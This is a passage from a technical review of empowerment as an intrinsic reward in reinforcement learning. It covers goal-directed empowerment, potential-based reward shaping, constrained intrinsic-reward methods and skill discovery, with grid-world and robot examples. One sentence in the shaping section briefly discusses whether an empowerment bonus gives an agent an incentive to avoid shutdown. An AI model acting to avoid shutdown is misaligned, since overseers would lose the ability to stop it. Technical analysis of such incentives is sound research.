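An agent could learn the weight instead of following a timetable. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a curiosity bonus. A small network assigns each state a weight between 0.1 and 2, and training raises the weight where a larger bonus tends to precede a high external return. They compared the method with five fixed weights on five small grid tasks. Agents using the method generally learned faster and more steadily where rewards were rare but informative. In two door-opening tasks, most weights ended up close to the minimum as the agent mastered the task.

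Applying this to empowerment would be harder in one respect. A small leftover weight on curiosity does little harm because curiosity fades as the agent gets to know its surroundings. Empowerment stays the same, since an open room offers as many options on the thousandth visit as on the first, so even a minimum weight of 0.1 would leave some bias.

Learning the weight also requires the agent to find some reward. In a large empty room where the return was almost always zero, the network had nothing to correlate the bonus with, so the weights stayed near their starting value and the method showed no clear advantage over a fixed weight. A schedule like Garg and colleagues' doesn't depend on finding reward, but it removes the bonus at the halfway point even if the agent hasn't found the goal.

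## Maximising empowerment subject to a required level of return

A designer who adds empowerment to reward has to decide how much reward one bit of empowerment is worth. It may be easier to decide how much return the agent may give up. Catenacci Volpi and Polani developed this alternative in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, published online in 2020 and in a journal in 2023. Their measure is the highest empowerment among ways of acting that keep the expected return above a required level. They used it on small grids to measure how much empowerment an agent loses by pursuing a goal. However, an agent can meet their requirement and still never reach the goal.

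### Which ways of acting still count

Suppose an agent in state s carries out a sequence a of n moves and then follows the best policy for the task. Let Q(s, a) be the return it can expect. Goal-directed empowerment is the usual maximum over distributions of action sequences, except that the average Q has to reach a threshold q(s):

E_goal(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), subject to average of Q(s, a) ≥ q(s)

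In the earlier example with two rooms, actions 1 and 2 lead to the left room, and action 3 leads to the right room and a reward of 1. If the designer requires an average reward of 0.5 or less, the agent can use both rooms equally often and keep its one bit of empowerment. If the designer requires 0.8, the agent must go right at least four times in five, and its empowerment falls to 0.72 bits. If the designer requires 1, the agent must always go right, and its empowerment is zero. No distribution over actions satisfies a requirement above 1.

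The condition applies to the average return, so an action sequence that leads away from the goal can still count as an option if the agent uses it rarely enough. Each state also needs its own threshold, because a single threshold on the return averaged over the whole grid wouldn't determine how much return the agent may give up in any particular cell.

### One more term in the iteration

Catenacci Volpi and Polani compute this with the Arimoto–Blahut iteration, but they add the value of each sequence, weighted by a multiplier µ, to d(a), the score for how distinctive its outcomes are:

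new p(a) ∝ p(a) × 2 to the power of [ d(a) + µ Q(s, a) ]

(They use e as the base, which only changes the scale of µ.) At µ = 0, this is the original iteration. As µ grows, probability shifts towards sequences that serve the task. In the two-room example with µ = 2, one pass changes the probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/10, 1/10 and 4/5. A second pass leaves them unchanged, so µ = 2 corresponds to a requirement of 0.8.

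In principle, the designer chooses the requirement q(s) and solves for the µ that just satisfies it. If the distribution that maximises ordinary empowerment already meets the requirement, µ is zero. But Catenacci Volpi and Polani chose µ directly in their experiments and used the same value in every state. They had considered letting the agent give up a fixed amount of return in each state, but thought the resulting adjustments would be hard to compare between states.

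Fixing µ removes much of the benefit of the constraint, because the iteration then maximises mutual information plus µ times the average Q, which is a weighted sum again. The designer has to choose the weight and finds out only afterwards what level of return it corresponds to.

### Why the agent needs a separate policy

An agent that always moved to the neighbouring state with the most goal-directed empowerment could stay far from the goal forever, because the measure counts the ways to make adequate progress from a state, regardless of how far that state is from the goal.

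Suppose the charger is in a corner of the five-by-five grid and each step before arrival gives a reward of −1. If the agent must achieve the maximum return, only shortest paths count. From any cell at least two columns and two rows from the charger, two steps towards it can take the agent to three different cells (two along the row, two along the column, or one of each), which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. From a cell on either of the charger's walls, including the cells beside the charger, the agent can reach only one cell this way, which gives zero. An agent that starts in the far corner therefore has no reason to move, because no cell scores higher than 1.58 bits.

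Catenacci Volpi and Polani found a similar pattern on a 23-by-23 grid with three rooms. Goal-directed empowerment was low along the straight routes to the goal and fell further closer to the goal, because an agent there has fewer good ways to reach it. Walls on the side away from the goal lowered this empowerment more than other walls did. Catenacci Volpi and Polani explain that the wall limits the agent's movement there and that the distribution over sequences gives a low probability to moving away from the goal.

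So they defined a separate policy, which gives each action the score

average over s′ of [ r + µ Q̄(s′) + E_goal(s′) ]

and takes the action with the highest score. Here r is the immediate reward, and Q̄(s′) is the average Q in the next state under the distribution that achieves its goal-directed empowerment. The agent now has a reason to approach the goal, because Q̄ rises on the way there.

The scores still depend on Q, which is calculated as if the agent will follow the best policy for the task after n moves, when it will actually keep following this new policy. Catenacci Volpi and Polani first tried to remove the mismatch by repeatedly computing the values under the agent's own policy, then using them to recompute goal-directed empowerment and obtain the next policy. This procedure oscillated without converging, so they kept Q fixed at its optimal values.

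They don't explain the oscillation. One possible cause is that a cautious policy may never reach the goal, which makes its values very low around where it stops. The next policy would then avoid that place, the values there would recover, and the agent would return. Leibfried and colleagues could prove that their algorithm converges because it optimises one discounted sum throughout, but in the double iteration no single quantity improves from one round to the next.

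### The price of a goal on a nine-by-nine grid

In the first experiment, the agent could move in four directions or stay put on a nine-by-nine grid with some internal walls. A move succeeded eight times in ten and otherwise took the agent sideways. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step until it reached the goal, with no discounting, and the horizon was two steps.

At µ = 0, the agent ignored the goal and only maximised its empowerment, which averaged 1.93 bits over all cells. Its regret was 1.78. At µ = 128, its policy was optimal, but its goal-directed empowerment was close to zero in most cells. Four cells kept about 0.4 bits because several two-step sequences from them were almost equally good. On this grid, committing fully to the goal therefore removed nearly all of the 1.93 bits.

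Between these extremes, Catenacci Volpi and Polani plotted the remaining empowerment against regret and got a curve that rises steadily. They suggest using such curves to compare tasks by how much freedom each leaves at a given level of performance. A task with many equally good routes should leave much more freedom than one with a single narrow route.

The regret of 1.78 is much smaller than what an agent driven by empowerment would actually lose, because it includes only the loss from choosing two moves for empowerment and then following the optimal policy. An agent that settles away from the goal keeps losing 1 per step, so its regret grows without limit. The average Q is also a poor indicator of whether the agent reaches the goal. At µ = 0.25 it was −8.08, much closer to the −8.40 of pure empowerment than to the −6.63 at µ = 128, yet the agent always reached the goal, passing through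 open areas where it could.

### Stopping at the mouth of a tunnel

The next experiment used a 12-by-12 grid with the goal at its edge. The shortest route led through a narrow tunnel, and every other route was considerably longer. With a horizon of four steps, an agent approaching the tunnel behaved as follows:

| µ | Average Q over all cells | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −14.61 | Stopped at the entrance |
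| 0.04 | −14.49 | Went in and stopped one cell past the entrance |
| 0.17 | −13.88 | Went through and reached the goal |

At µ = 0.03, getting one step closer to the goal adds only a few hundredths of a bit to the agent's score. Entering the tunnel lowers its empowerment by more than that, because inside the tunnel it can only go forwards or back. Going around would first take the agent further from the goal, which lowers Q. The agent stays where it is because neither alternative scores better.

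At µ = 0.17, the agent reached the goal from every cell on the grid. The average Q at this setting is only 0.73 higher than at µ = 0.03, which is less than the penalty for one step. A designer would have to set the required average within this narrow range to distinguish an agent that reaches the goal from one that stands at the tunnel forever.

The agent that stops also fails by the designer's standard, but the constraint doesn't reflect this failure. The agent loses 1 at every step forever, yet the calculation gives it an average of about −14.6, because Q is computed as if the agent will go straight to the goal after four more moves. Four moves later, the calculation uses the same assumption again.

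Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret this caution as doubt about whether the goal is final, with a larger µ representing more confidence. This helps to picture the behaviour, but the agent at the tunnel has no estimate of how likely the goal is to move. An agent with real uncertainty would make that estimate and weigh it against what it would lose by waiting. If the goal had stayed in the same place for a thousand steps, such an agent would normally become more confident and go in.

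### When the goal moves

The main argument for accepting this drawback is that goals can change. In the experiment described earlier, the cautious agent (with µ = 0.03 and a horizon of three) had set off around a tunnel when the goal moved to a random cell without warning. From then on it did no worse than the optimal agent and perhaps slightly better.

The comparison mixes two effects. When the goal jumps, the cautious agent may be in a better position, but it then replans with the same caution and may take a longer route to the new goal. If both agents had switched to the optimal policy at that moment, any difference would have come only from their positions. The benefit of being in the open could therefore be larger than it appears in the results.

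The test also favours caution because it covers only runs in which the goal moves. Suppose going around the tunnel takes four extra steps when the goal stays where it is, and a better position saves half a step when the goal moves. Caution then saves steps on average only if the goal moves in more than eight out of nine runs. The test used one layout, one starting cell and one value of µ, and the text reports no significance test. It also doesn't explain how a trial was counted if the cautious agent would stop short of the new goal, as it had at the tunnel.

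The new goals were also equally likely to appear anywhere, which is the case in which empowerment has some theoretical support. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has a set of skills and picks the best one after learning the reward. They assume a finite world in which each state's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance equal to the number of states. If J is the average reward the agent then earns, they prove that

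J ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

so J is at least about half the mutual information, measured with natural logarithms. An agent with many distinguishable skills is therefore guaranteed some ability to adapt.

The guarantee doesn't mean more empowerment always leads to better adaptation. Ji and colleagues compare a state with two sharply distinct outcomes to one with three outcomes that the agent can reach less reliably. The first has higher empowerment, but the second lets the agent adapt better. They also prove that, if some states are more likely to carry reward than others, a state can have any amount of empowerment yet offer almost no ability to adapt. The same can happen in continuous worlds with any reward that varies smoothly from place to place. Most designers would have some idea of where the next goal is likely to be, so the random jumps on the grid are a favourable test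 for empowerment.

### A penalty or a slippery floor

In the last experiment, the agent had to choose between losing more reward and having less control over its movements. It could go to either of two goals on a 13-by-13 grid. The route to the first goal passed through cells that reduced its reward by 1.5 instead of 1. On the way to the second, it crossed cells where it slipped sideways one time in five, compared with one time in a hundred elsewhere.

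With µ = 10.2 and a horizon of four, the agent crossed the slippery cells, as an agent maximising average return would. With µ = 6.7, it went through a penalty cell to the other goal. In both cases, it first walked up the middle of the grid, where goal-directed empowerment was highest because both goals were still within easy reach. It turned off only where it had to choose between them.

The experiment shows that the method treats noise as a loss of control, which simpler measures of how central a cell is may not do. It is weaker evidence that giving up return to avoid noise is a good idea. The average return already includes the steps an agent loses by slipping, so the longer-term benefit must come from something the reward leaves out, such as damage to a real robot. Delaying the choice of goal is also not much of an achievement, because the agent that matched the return-maximising choice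 delayed too, so waiting appears to have reduced the return little or not at all. Neither goal moved or disappeared, so the experiment did not test whether waiting helps.

### What the method needs to know in advance

All of these worlds are small grids in which the agent sees the complete state and knows the dynamics. In every experiment, the calculation also started from the optimal value function, which requires a perfect solution to the task. Catenacci Volpi and Polani point out that a less informed agent could use a less accurate value function, but they didn't try this. The threshold would then apply to an estimated return, which may differ from the return the agent actually gets. They say they were studying planning and didn't intend to speed up learning.

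The designer also has to find µ by trial and error, and a value that works on one grid may not work on another. At 0.03, the agent stopped at one tunnel and walked around the other. A value of 0.17 was enough to get the agent through the first tunnel, but even at 6.7 the agent on the last grid chose the penalised route. The horizons also differed between these experiments, which changes how many bits of empowerment the agent can gain or lose.

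Catenacci Volpi and Polani expected existing approximations of empowerment to help extend the method to continuous and partly observed worlds, but in a later project they returned to a weighted sum. In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi trained agents to put a can in a waste bin on a ten-by-ten grid. An agent could push the can itself or first fetch a tool for carrying it. Without empowerment, agents took about 37,400 episodes on average to reach the best solution. A bonus for empowerment over the whole state reduced this to 31,000, and a bonus for empowerment over the can's position alone reduced it to 28,800. Rasheed and colleagues suspect that the first bonus helped less because the bin was in a cell with low empowerment. Goal-directed empowerment was meant to handle this same conflict between empowerment and the goal.

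### Empowered skills

An earlier method had already combined reward with a variety of outcomes on simulated robot arms. Gabriel, Akrour and colleagues, in *Empowered Skills* (2017), maximised

J(π) + β H(O)

where J is the expected reward and H(O) is the entropy of an outcome that the designer chooses, such as where a table-tennis ball lands. If the robot's movements have predictable results, this entropy measures the same thing as the mutual information between movements and outcomes. Otherwise it also counts random scatter. The method does contain a constraint, but it limits how far the policy can change in one update and doesn't guarantee any level of reward.

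In the table-tennis task, the robot had to return a ball to a target near the edge of the table. An ordinary learning algorithm always hit the same spot and earned an average reward of 18.1. At β = 100, the landing places spread over a wide area, adding about 7.5 bits of entropy, and the reward fell only to 17.4. At β = 1,000, the robot gained another 1.8 bits, but some balls went into the net and the reward fell to 10.5. The robot had also moved the centre of its shots from the target towards the middle of the table. With the same spread centred on the target, about half the shots would have missed the table.

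A constraint on reward would suit this trade-off. A designer willing to lose 5% of the reward would want the most variety available with a reward of at least 17.2, and among the values tested, β = 100 comes closest. Gabriel and colleagues had to train at several values of β to find out how much reward the agent would lose at each.

The amount of reward lost also depends on whether the reward and the chosen outcome concern the same thing. In another task, an arm with five joints had to bring its tip to a target, and the outcome was the position of its middle joint. The tip can reach the target with the middle joint in many places, so the arm could vary its posture without missing. Increasing β from 100 to 10,000 added 7.7 bits of entropy, while the average reward fell from −4,032 to −4,406, a small change compared with the variation between runs. In table tennis, the reward depended directly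 on where the ball landed, so the robot could add variety only by missing the target more often.

### Learned policies with a required return

Later methods apply the requirement to the return that a learned policy actually earns. This avoids the failure at the tunnel, because an agent that stops permanently will not meet the requirement. Most of these methods maximise the differences among a set of behaviours, which is closer to effective empowerment than to the control available from a state.

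*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) trains a set of skills to be as distinguishable as possible while requiring every skill to come within ε of the best return. Requiring this of every skill is much stricter than requiring it only on average. If every skill in the two-room example has to go right at least 80% of the time, the choice between a skill that always goes right and one that does so 80% of the time transmits only about 0.11 bits, compared with 0.72 bits under the average requirement.

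The required level can be hard to set because the best possible return is usually unknown, as *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) points out. Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent and use its highest return as an estimate. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), one policy in the set learns from external reward alone, and the others must earn a given fraction of its return. *Dual-Force* (2025) describes the same kind of requirement, but relative to an expert's performance. If the reference policy is poor, the requirement will be too low, and skills that meet it may still do the task badly.

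Several of these methods also adjust the multiplier during training. In *CIM* (2022), the update is

new µ = µ − η (return − required return)

where η is a small step size. If the agent earns 80 when the requirement is 90, and η is 0.01, µ rises by 0.1 and return counts for more in the next round. Once the agent exceeds the requirement, µ falls again. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) does the equivalent for robot navigation by putting the multiplier on the intrinsic reward and raising it when the agent meets the requirement. The designer no longer has to guess an exchange rate, and can specify a level of performance instead, as the original definition of goal-directed empowerment intended.

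A strict return requirement also limits what the agent can prepare for. Kumar and colleagues wanted their agent to cope with obstacles and failed motors by trying each of its skills for one episode and keeping the best. Their analysis covers changes to the world where the best policy after the change would also have earned nearly the full return before it. For example, if the first route to a goal is blocked, an agent that has learned a second route with nearly the same return can still get there. The analysis doesn't cover a goal that moves to the opposite corner, because a policy that goes there would have earned almost nothing before the move. To prepare for that, the agent would have to practise behaviour that its current task doesn't reward.

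## Using empowerment as an exploration bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

An agent may also need to practise unrewarded behaviour to discover the reward for its current task. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, rewarded a simulated robot arm only when it lifted an object above a certain height. A standard learning algorithm received almost no reward throughout training, because an arm that moves at random rarely picks anything up. An empowerment bonus gives the arm something to learn from before it finds the reward. But if the bonus has a fixed weight, it keeps biasing the agent even after the agent has found the reward.

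Gradually reducing the weight to zero removes this bias. Another solution is to design the bonus so that it can't change which policy is best, however large its weight.

### A bonus that adds up to the same total

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a bonus with this property. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

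F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Over a run of N steps, almost everything cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the task, the first term on the right vanishes. In a run that never ends, the term approaches zero because γᴺ does. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

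*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the world, any bonus of another form can make a worse policy look best. Reward shaping is the practice of adding rewards to guide learning, and Ng and colleagues trace some of its well-known failures to such bonuses.

### Finishing the task on the five-by-five grid

Let Φ be the agent's two-step empowerment, and suppose the run ends when the agent reaches a charger in the corner. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks there from the centre receives these bonuses:

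| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a cell beside the centre | 3.70 | 3.58 | −0.15 |
| To a cell diagonal to the centre | 3.58 | 3.46 | −0.16 |
| To a cell beside the corner | 3.46 | 3.00 | −0.49 |
| Into the corner, where the run ends | 3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |

For the agent that finishes, the discounted sum is −3.70. An agent that stays in the centre forever gets 0.99 × 3.70 − 3.70 = −0.037 at every step, and the discounted sum of these is also −3.70. The total penalty is therefore the same whether the agent loses its options all at once by finishing or keeps them forever.

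Any positive reward for finishing is therefore enough, whereas the same agent needed a reward of about 370β when it received its empowerment directly at every step. The trade-off weight β also no longer matters, because multiplying the potential by β multiplies both totals by β. If the agent instead receives a reward for every step it spends on the charger, the threshold of 1.13β disappears for the same reason.

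The bonus also no longer gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, as long as the designer sets the potential to zero in the switched-off state too. The agent may still avoid shutdown because it hasn't yet collected its external reward.

If the designer leaves out γ and rewards the plain gain in empowerment, E(s′) − E(s), the agent loses nothing by staying in the centre but loses 3.60 bits by walking to the corner. The reward for finishing therefore has to exceed about 3.7β. That threshold is far lower than 370β, but the bonus still changes the best policy for any task with a smaller reward.

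### When the guarantee holds

The potential has to be zero at the end of every run, including runs cut off by a time limit. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit this correction to Grześ, who noticed that an agent can otherwise change its total reward by finishing in a different state. Suppose each run on the grid stops after ten steps and the final cell keeps its ordinary potential. An agent that ends in the centre then gets about 1.01β more than one that ends in the corner, and a small reward for being on the charger would not make up for the difference.

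The discount factor γ also has to be below 1 unless every run ends. With γ = 1, an agent loses 3.70 bits if it finishes but nothing if it stays in the centre forever.

A learned estimate of empowerment changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the potential can change over time without affecting the best policy, provided the bonus uses the potential at each moment:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

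The terms cancel only if the program subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent entered. For example, the estimate for the centre might be 3.0 bits when the agent arrives and 3.7 bits when it leaves. If the program subtracts the new estimate, the agent loses 0.7 bits more than it gained.

Using the effective empowerment of the policy in training as the potential causes another problem. Two policies then have different starting potentials, so their total bonuses differ, and a policy can gain by exerting less control at the start. The designer can avoid this by freezing the empowerment estimate while the algorithm compares policies.

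### Learning can still be slow

The theorem covers the policy the agent would reach with perfect learning, not how long learning takes. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner without the bonus that starts with different estimates of its actions' values. On the grid, using empowerment as the potential has the same effect as initially valuing every action in the centre at 3.70 and every action in the corner at 2.58.

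The bonus therefore helps if this initial guess resembles the truth. Suppose the designer could set Φ(s) to V(s), the best return available from each state. The reward and bonus for an action would then be

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

On average this is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew V would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate of V can still help. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

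Empowerment is a good guess at a state's value if the goal lies near places with many options. When the charger is in the corner, every step towards it from the centre brings a negative bonus, and the most direct steps bring the largest penalties. The theorem guarantees that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged even when empowerment conflicts with the goal, as it does here. The agent will eventually learn to go to the charger, but it may take longer than an agent with no bonus.

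### Making other bonuses cancel

Most intrinsic rewards are not differences of potentials. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, acknowledges that they may therefore change the best policy, although they have helped agents explore in many experiments. Forbes and colleagues devised a way to convert them into differences of potentials. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the agent receives its intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of a run, when it loses all the intrinsic reward it has accumulated. The total intrinsic reward is then zero for every run, so it can't favour one policy over another. The proof requires that the intrinsic reward at each step doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later.

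On the grid, this can produce a large final penalty. An agent that spent 99 steps in the centre would receive 366 bits, then lose about 631 on the hundredth step. The penalty has to be larger than the total bonus because it comes later and is discounted more. A learning algorithm then has to learn that the penalty doesn't mean the agent's last action was bad. The run also has to end. If it can go on forever, an agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing, and the original problem returns.

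Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion on two small tasks. In DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and in Cliff Walking it has to get past a cliff. The conversion prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. The experiments tested the conversion, not empowerment in particular. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) later extended the conversion to a broader family of bonuses, and proved that this family includes every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies.

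*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats learning itself as the decision problem. The state includes everything the agent has observed so far, so a potential can depend on the agent's whole history h. One of the paper's examples is the number of different states the agent has visited, which can't exceed 25 on the grid. Once the agent has seen every cell, the bonus is 0.99 × 25 − 25 = −0.25 at every step whatever the agent does, so it no longer influences the agent's choices.

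They prove that this works for any potential over histories that never decreases and has an upper limit. An agent guided by such a bonus can't settle permanently on a policy that earns a high combined reward but a poor external one. Empowerment has an upper limit on the grid, but it decreases when the agent leaves the centre. A designer could instead use the highest empowerment the agent has reached so far:

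Φ(h) = max of E(s) over all states s in h

An agent that starts in the corner would raise this potential from 2.58 to 3.70 on its way to the centre, and could then walk back without lowering it. The drawback is that the bonus guides the agent to the centre only once.

Lidayan and colleagues classify empowerment as a bonus that encourages an agent to gather useful information and discourages it from visiting states it might overrate. But they tested other bonuses. Their experiments covered a simple gambling problem with unknown odds, a curiosity bonus that attracts agents to random noise, and Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In Mountain Car, their bonus improved exploration without changing the agent's final goal.

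In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen and colleagues leave the bonus itself unchanged and adjust its relative weight during training. They train one policy on external reward alone and another, the exploring policy, on external plus intrinsic reward. The exploring policy must get as much external return as the first policy, and when it falls short, a multiplier α increases the weight on external reward. The two policies take turns collecting experience. If the exploring policy finds external reward, the first policy can learn from that experience and raise the return that the exploring policy must match.

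Suppose the run on the grid ends at the charger with a reward of 1, and β = 1. The exploring agent stays in the centre at first. Once the other policy has learned to reach the charger, α rises until external reward counts for about 370 times as much as before, and the exploring agent goes to the charger too. But if neither policy ever finds the charger, both earn nothing, so the requirement is satisfied and nothing makes α rise. Forbes and colleagues also point out that the method needs extra networks, settings and optimisation steps, and lacks their guarantee about the best policy. Chen and colleagues designed it for exploration bonuses in general, not for empowerment.

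### Estimating empowerment from recordings

Garg and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of empowerment as an exploration bonus. Their bonus comes from recordings and fades out during training.

Learning from recordings is difficult because nobody knows what the agent in them was trying to do. The usual classifier tries to name the skill that produced an outcome, but recordings don't come with labelled skills. Garg and colleagues therefore train 50 new skills on the recorded data and predict where each would lead without ever running it. Let p_z(s₊ | s, a) be the probability that an agent is in s₊ at a random later moment if it takes action a in state s and then follows skill z. This satisfies

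p_z(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) × [1 if s₊ = s, otherwise 0] + γ × average of p_z(s₊ | s′)

The equation connects a state only to the one that follows it, so the network can learn from any recorded step, whatever skill or purpose lay behind it. The estimate of empowerment in state s is then

average over z and s₊ of log₂ [ p_z(s₊ | s) / average over all skills of p(s₊ | s) ]

and training changes the skills to increase it. With 50 skills it can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. (Garg and colleagues use natural logarithms.)

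Two additions keep the estimate meaningful. Random noise in the skills' actions stops two paths that run side by side from counting as completely different. A penalty keeps the skills close to the recorded actions, because predictions about other actions are unreliable.

The penalty must be neither too weak nor too strong. In one set of AntSoccer recordings, the ant mostly dribbled when it was near the ball. With a penalty of 0.001, estimated empowerment was highest around the ball. With a penalty of 0.01, all the skills imitated the dribbling, so the network could no longer distinguish them, and estimated empowerment was low around the ball. An estimate from recordings can therefore reflect what the recorded agent tended to do as well as what it could have done.

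With suitable settings, the maps look sensible. Empowerment is highest at the junctions of a maze, falls in dead ends and drops sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. Garg and colleagues adapted four other estimators to recordings, and none produced a comparable map. They judged the maps by plausibility because nobody can compute the true values in these worlds.

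Whether the bonus helped depended on the task and on the recordings:

| Task | Possible goals | Steps allowed | Recordings with which the bonus helped | Recordings with which it made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 25 | 1,000 | Long routes; short fragments | Random wandering |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 41 | 1,000 | Short fragments | Long routes |
| AntSoccer | 8 | 500 | None | Long routes; short fragments |
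| Robot arm moving a cube | 30 | 200 | Purposeful play; noisy movements | None |

In AntSoccer, the ant starts about three units behind the ball, and all the goals are on the far side. One possible explanation for the lack of improvement is that the bonus draws the ant to the ball but doesn't help it push the ball to the right place.

Garg and colleagues also added empowerment to a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. On the cube task and in both mazes, the combination did better than the novelty bonus alone. This suggests empowerment gives the agent guidance it wouldn't get from novelty.

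None of the theorems above covers Garg and colleagues' bonus, because it depends on the highest empowerment anywhere in a run, including states the agent hasn't reached yet, and isn't a difference of potentials. While the bonus has weight, an agent whose goal is in a nearby dead end may do better on the combined objective by taking a detour through a junction. Fading out the bonus removes this incentive before training ends. But as Forbes and colleagues point out, any such schedule also takes away the benefit of the bonus for part of training, so the designer has to balance that benefit against the incentive to detour. Garg and colleagues don't report a comparison with a potential-based version, so it is unclear whether the agents could have kept the bonus to the end without harm.

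### Robot arms, locked doors and tools

The earlier evidence comes from simpler bonuses that stayed in place throughout training. Dai and colleagues wanted a robot to control objects instead of just moving its arm, so they measured only how much each action revealed about the object's next state. At first this measure was almost always zero because the arm rarely touched anything, and a network trained on such data can't learn where empowerment is high. So they started with a curiosity bonus, which led the arm to interact with the object, then gradually shifted the weight to empowerment.

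Agents with the empowerment bonus learned to lift a box, a cylinder and a sphere with one robot, and a box with another. In all four tasks they earned more of the lifting reward sooner than agents with either of two curiosity bonuses, although one of these did better on the first robot's box after long training. The advantage was clearer for the cylinder and sphere, which roll away unless the robot handles them carefully. Only agents with the empowerment bonus learned to pick up the cylinder directly from above. Agents with one of the curiosity bonuses knocked it over first.

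In a harder task, the robot had to move an object to a target position, which was in the air half the time. The comparison method, Hindsight Experience Replay, learns from failed attempts by treating whatever they achieved as the goal. It levelled off at a success rate of about 0.5, roughly what a robot would achieve by only pushing the object around the table. Three of the ten runs that used empowerment reached a success rate of about 1. Empowerment can therefore help a robot discover lifting, but it didn't do so reliably here.

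These tasks suit the bonus particularly well because a robot with a firm grip on an object has a lot of control over it and has nearly completed the task. The choice of sensed variables also matters here. When Garg and colleagues included the gripper among them, they found that lifting lowered empowerment.

The results are more mixed on grids with locked doors. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained two networks to predict what the agent would sense next, and gave only one of them the agent's action. The bonus was the difference between their errors, which is large when the action matters. The table shows the average number of steps before the agents reliably succeeded, over ten runs each:

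| Task | No bonus | Curiosity bonus | Empowerment-style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| One locked door and a key | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| A key behind one door and a ball behind another | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

Empowerment made a large difference in the first task, though curiosity was twice as fast. In the second, no difference was statistically significant, partly because one run in ten failed completely with empowerment, as did one in ten without a bonus. In the third, empowerment beat both alternatives, but its lead over the agent without a bonus was only just significant (p = 0.041). Massari and colleagues also tuned the networks by hand for each task, and their bonus corresponds to empowerment only under several assumptions. They describe the results as preliminary.

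Rasheed and colleagues also tested whether a bonus for control over an object helps more when the agent has a better tool. They gave agents either a picker, which holds on to a can, or a broom, which only pushes it. Averaged over the grid, empowerment over the can's position was 0.52 bits with the picker, 0.28 with the broom and 0.23 with no tool. The bonus reduced the number of episodes needed to learn the task from about 15,600 to 11,700 with the picker, and from 52,900 to 37,700 with the broom. Agents with the picker learned much faster with or without the bonus, but the bonus saved a similar proportion of episodes with either tool, roughly a quarter.

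Rasheed and colleagues never faded their bonus, yet their agents still came close to the best possible return, probably because each step before completion carried a penalty of 1. In the first experiment, the highest reported empowerment over the can was 4.3 bits, which at a weight of 0.07 gave a bonus of 0.30 per step. An agent that delayed finishing to keep its control over the can would still have lost at least 0.70 per step. A fixed bonus that is always smaller than the penalty for waiting can't make it worthwhile to wait forever, though it can still lead an agent to take a longer route.

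## Learning skills without reward and choosing among them with reward

In the AntSoccer example with the net, the ant would score every time if it learned from a reward to pick its scoring skill. This suggests splitting training into two phases. In the first, the agent learns a set of distinguishable skills without any task. In the second, it uses external reward to choose a skill, string several together or adjust one.

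The objective no longer includes empowerment in the second phase, when the agent uses reward to choose among its skills. The designer therefore doesn't have to weight empowerment against the task reward, and the agent is no longer rewarded just for staying in open spaces. But the agent may not have learned a skill that leads to the goal.

### A reward for being recognisable

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, developed the best-known version of the first phase. At the start of each run, their agent draws one of several equally likely labels z and follows the corresponding skill until the run ends. As in the method used in Crafter, the skill earns a reward when a classifier q can name its label. Here the classifier looks at one state at a time, so the reward at each step is

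r = log₂ [ q(z | s) / p(z) ]

With four equally likely skills, the reward is 2 bits in a state where the classifier is certain and correct. The classifier learns to identify each skill from the states it visits, and each skill learns to visit states where the classifier identifies it correctly. If two untrained skills wander around the middle of a room, but one is on the left slightly more often, the classifier learns this difference. That skill then gets more reward on the left and the other gets more on the right, so they move apart.

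The full objective has three terms:

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

The first term rewards skills that control which states the agent visits. The second rewards varied actions. The third discourages skills that differ only in their actions, because a robot arm that grips a cup harder without moving it has changed nothing an observer could see. After expanding the terms and cancelling, this leaves

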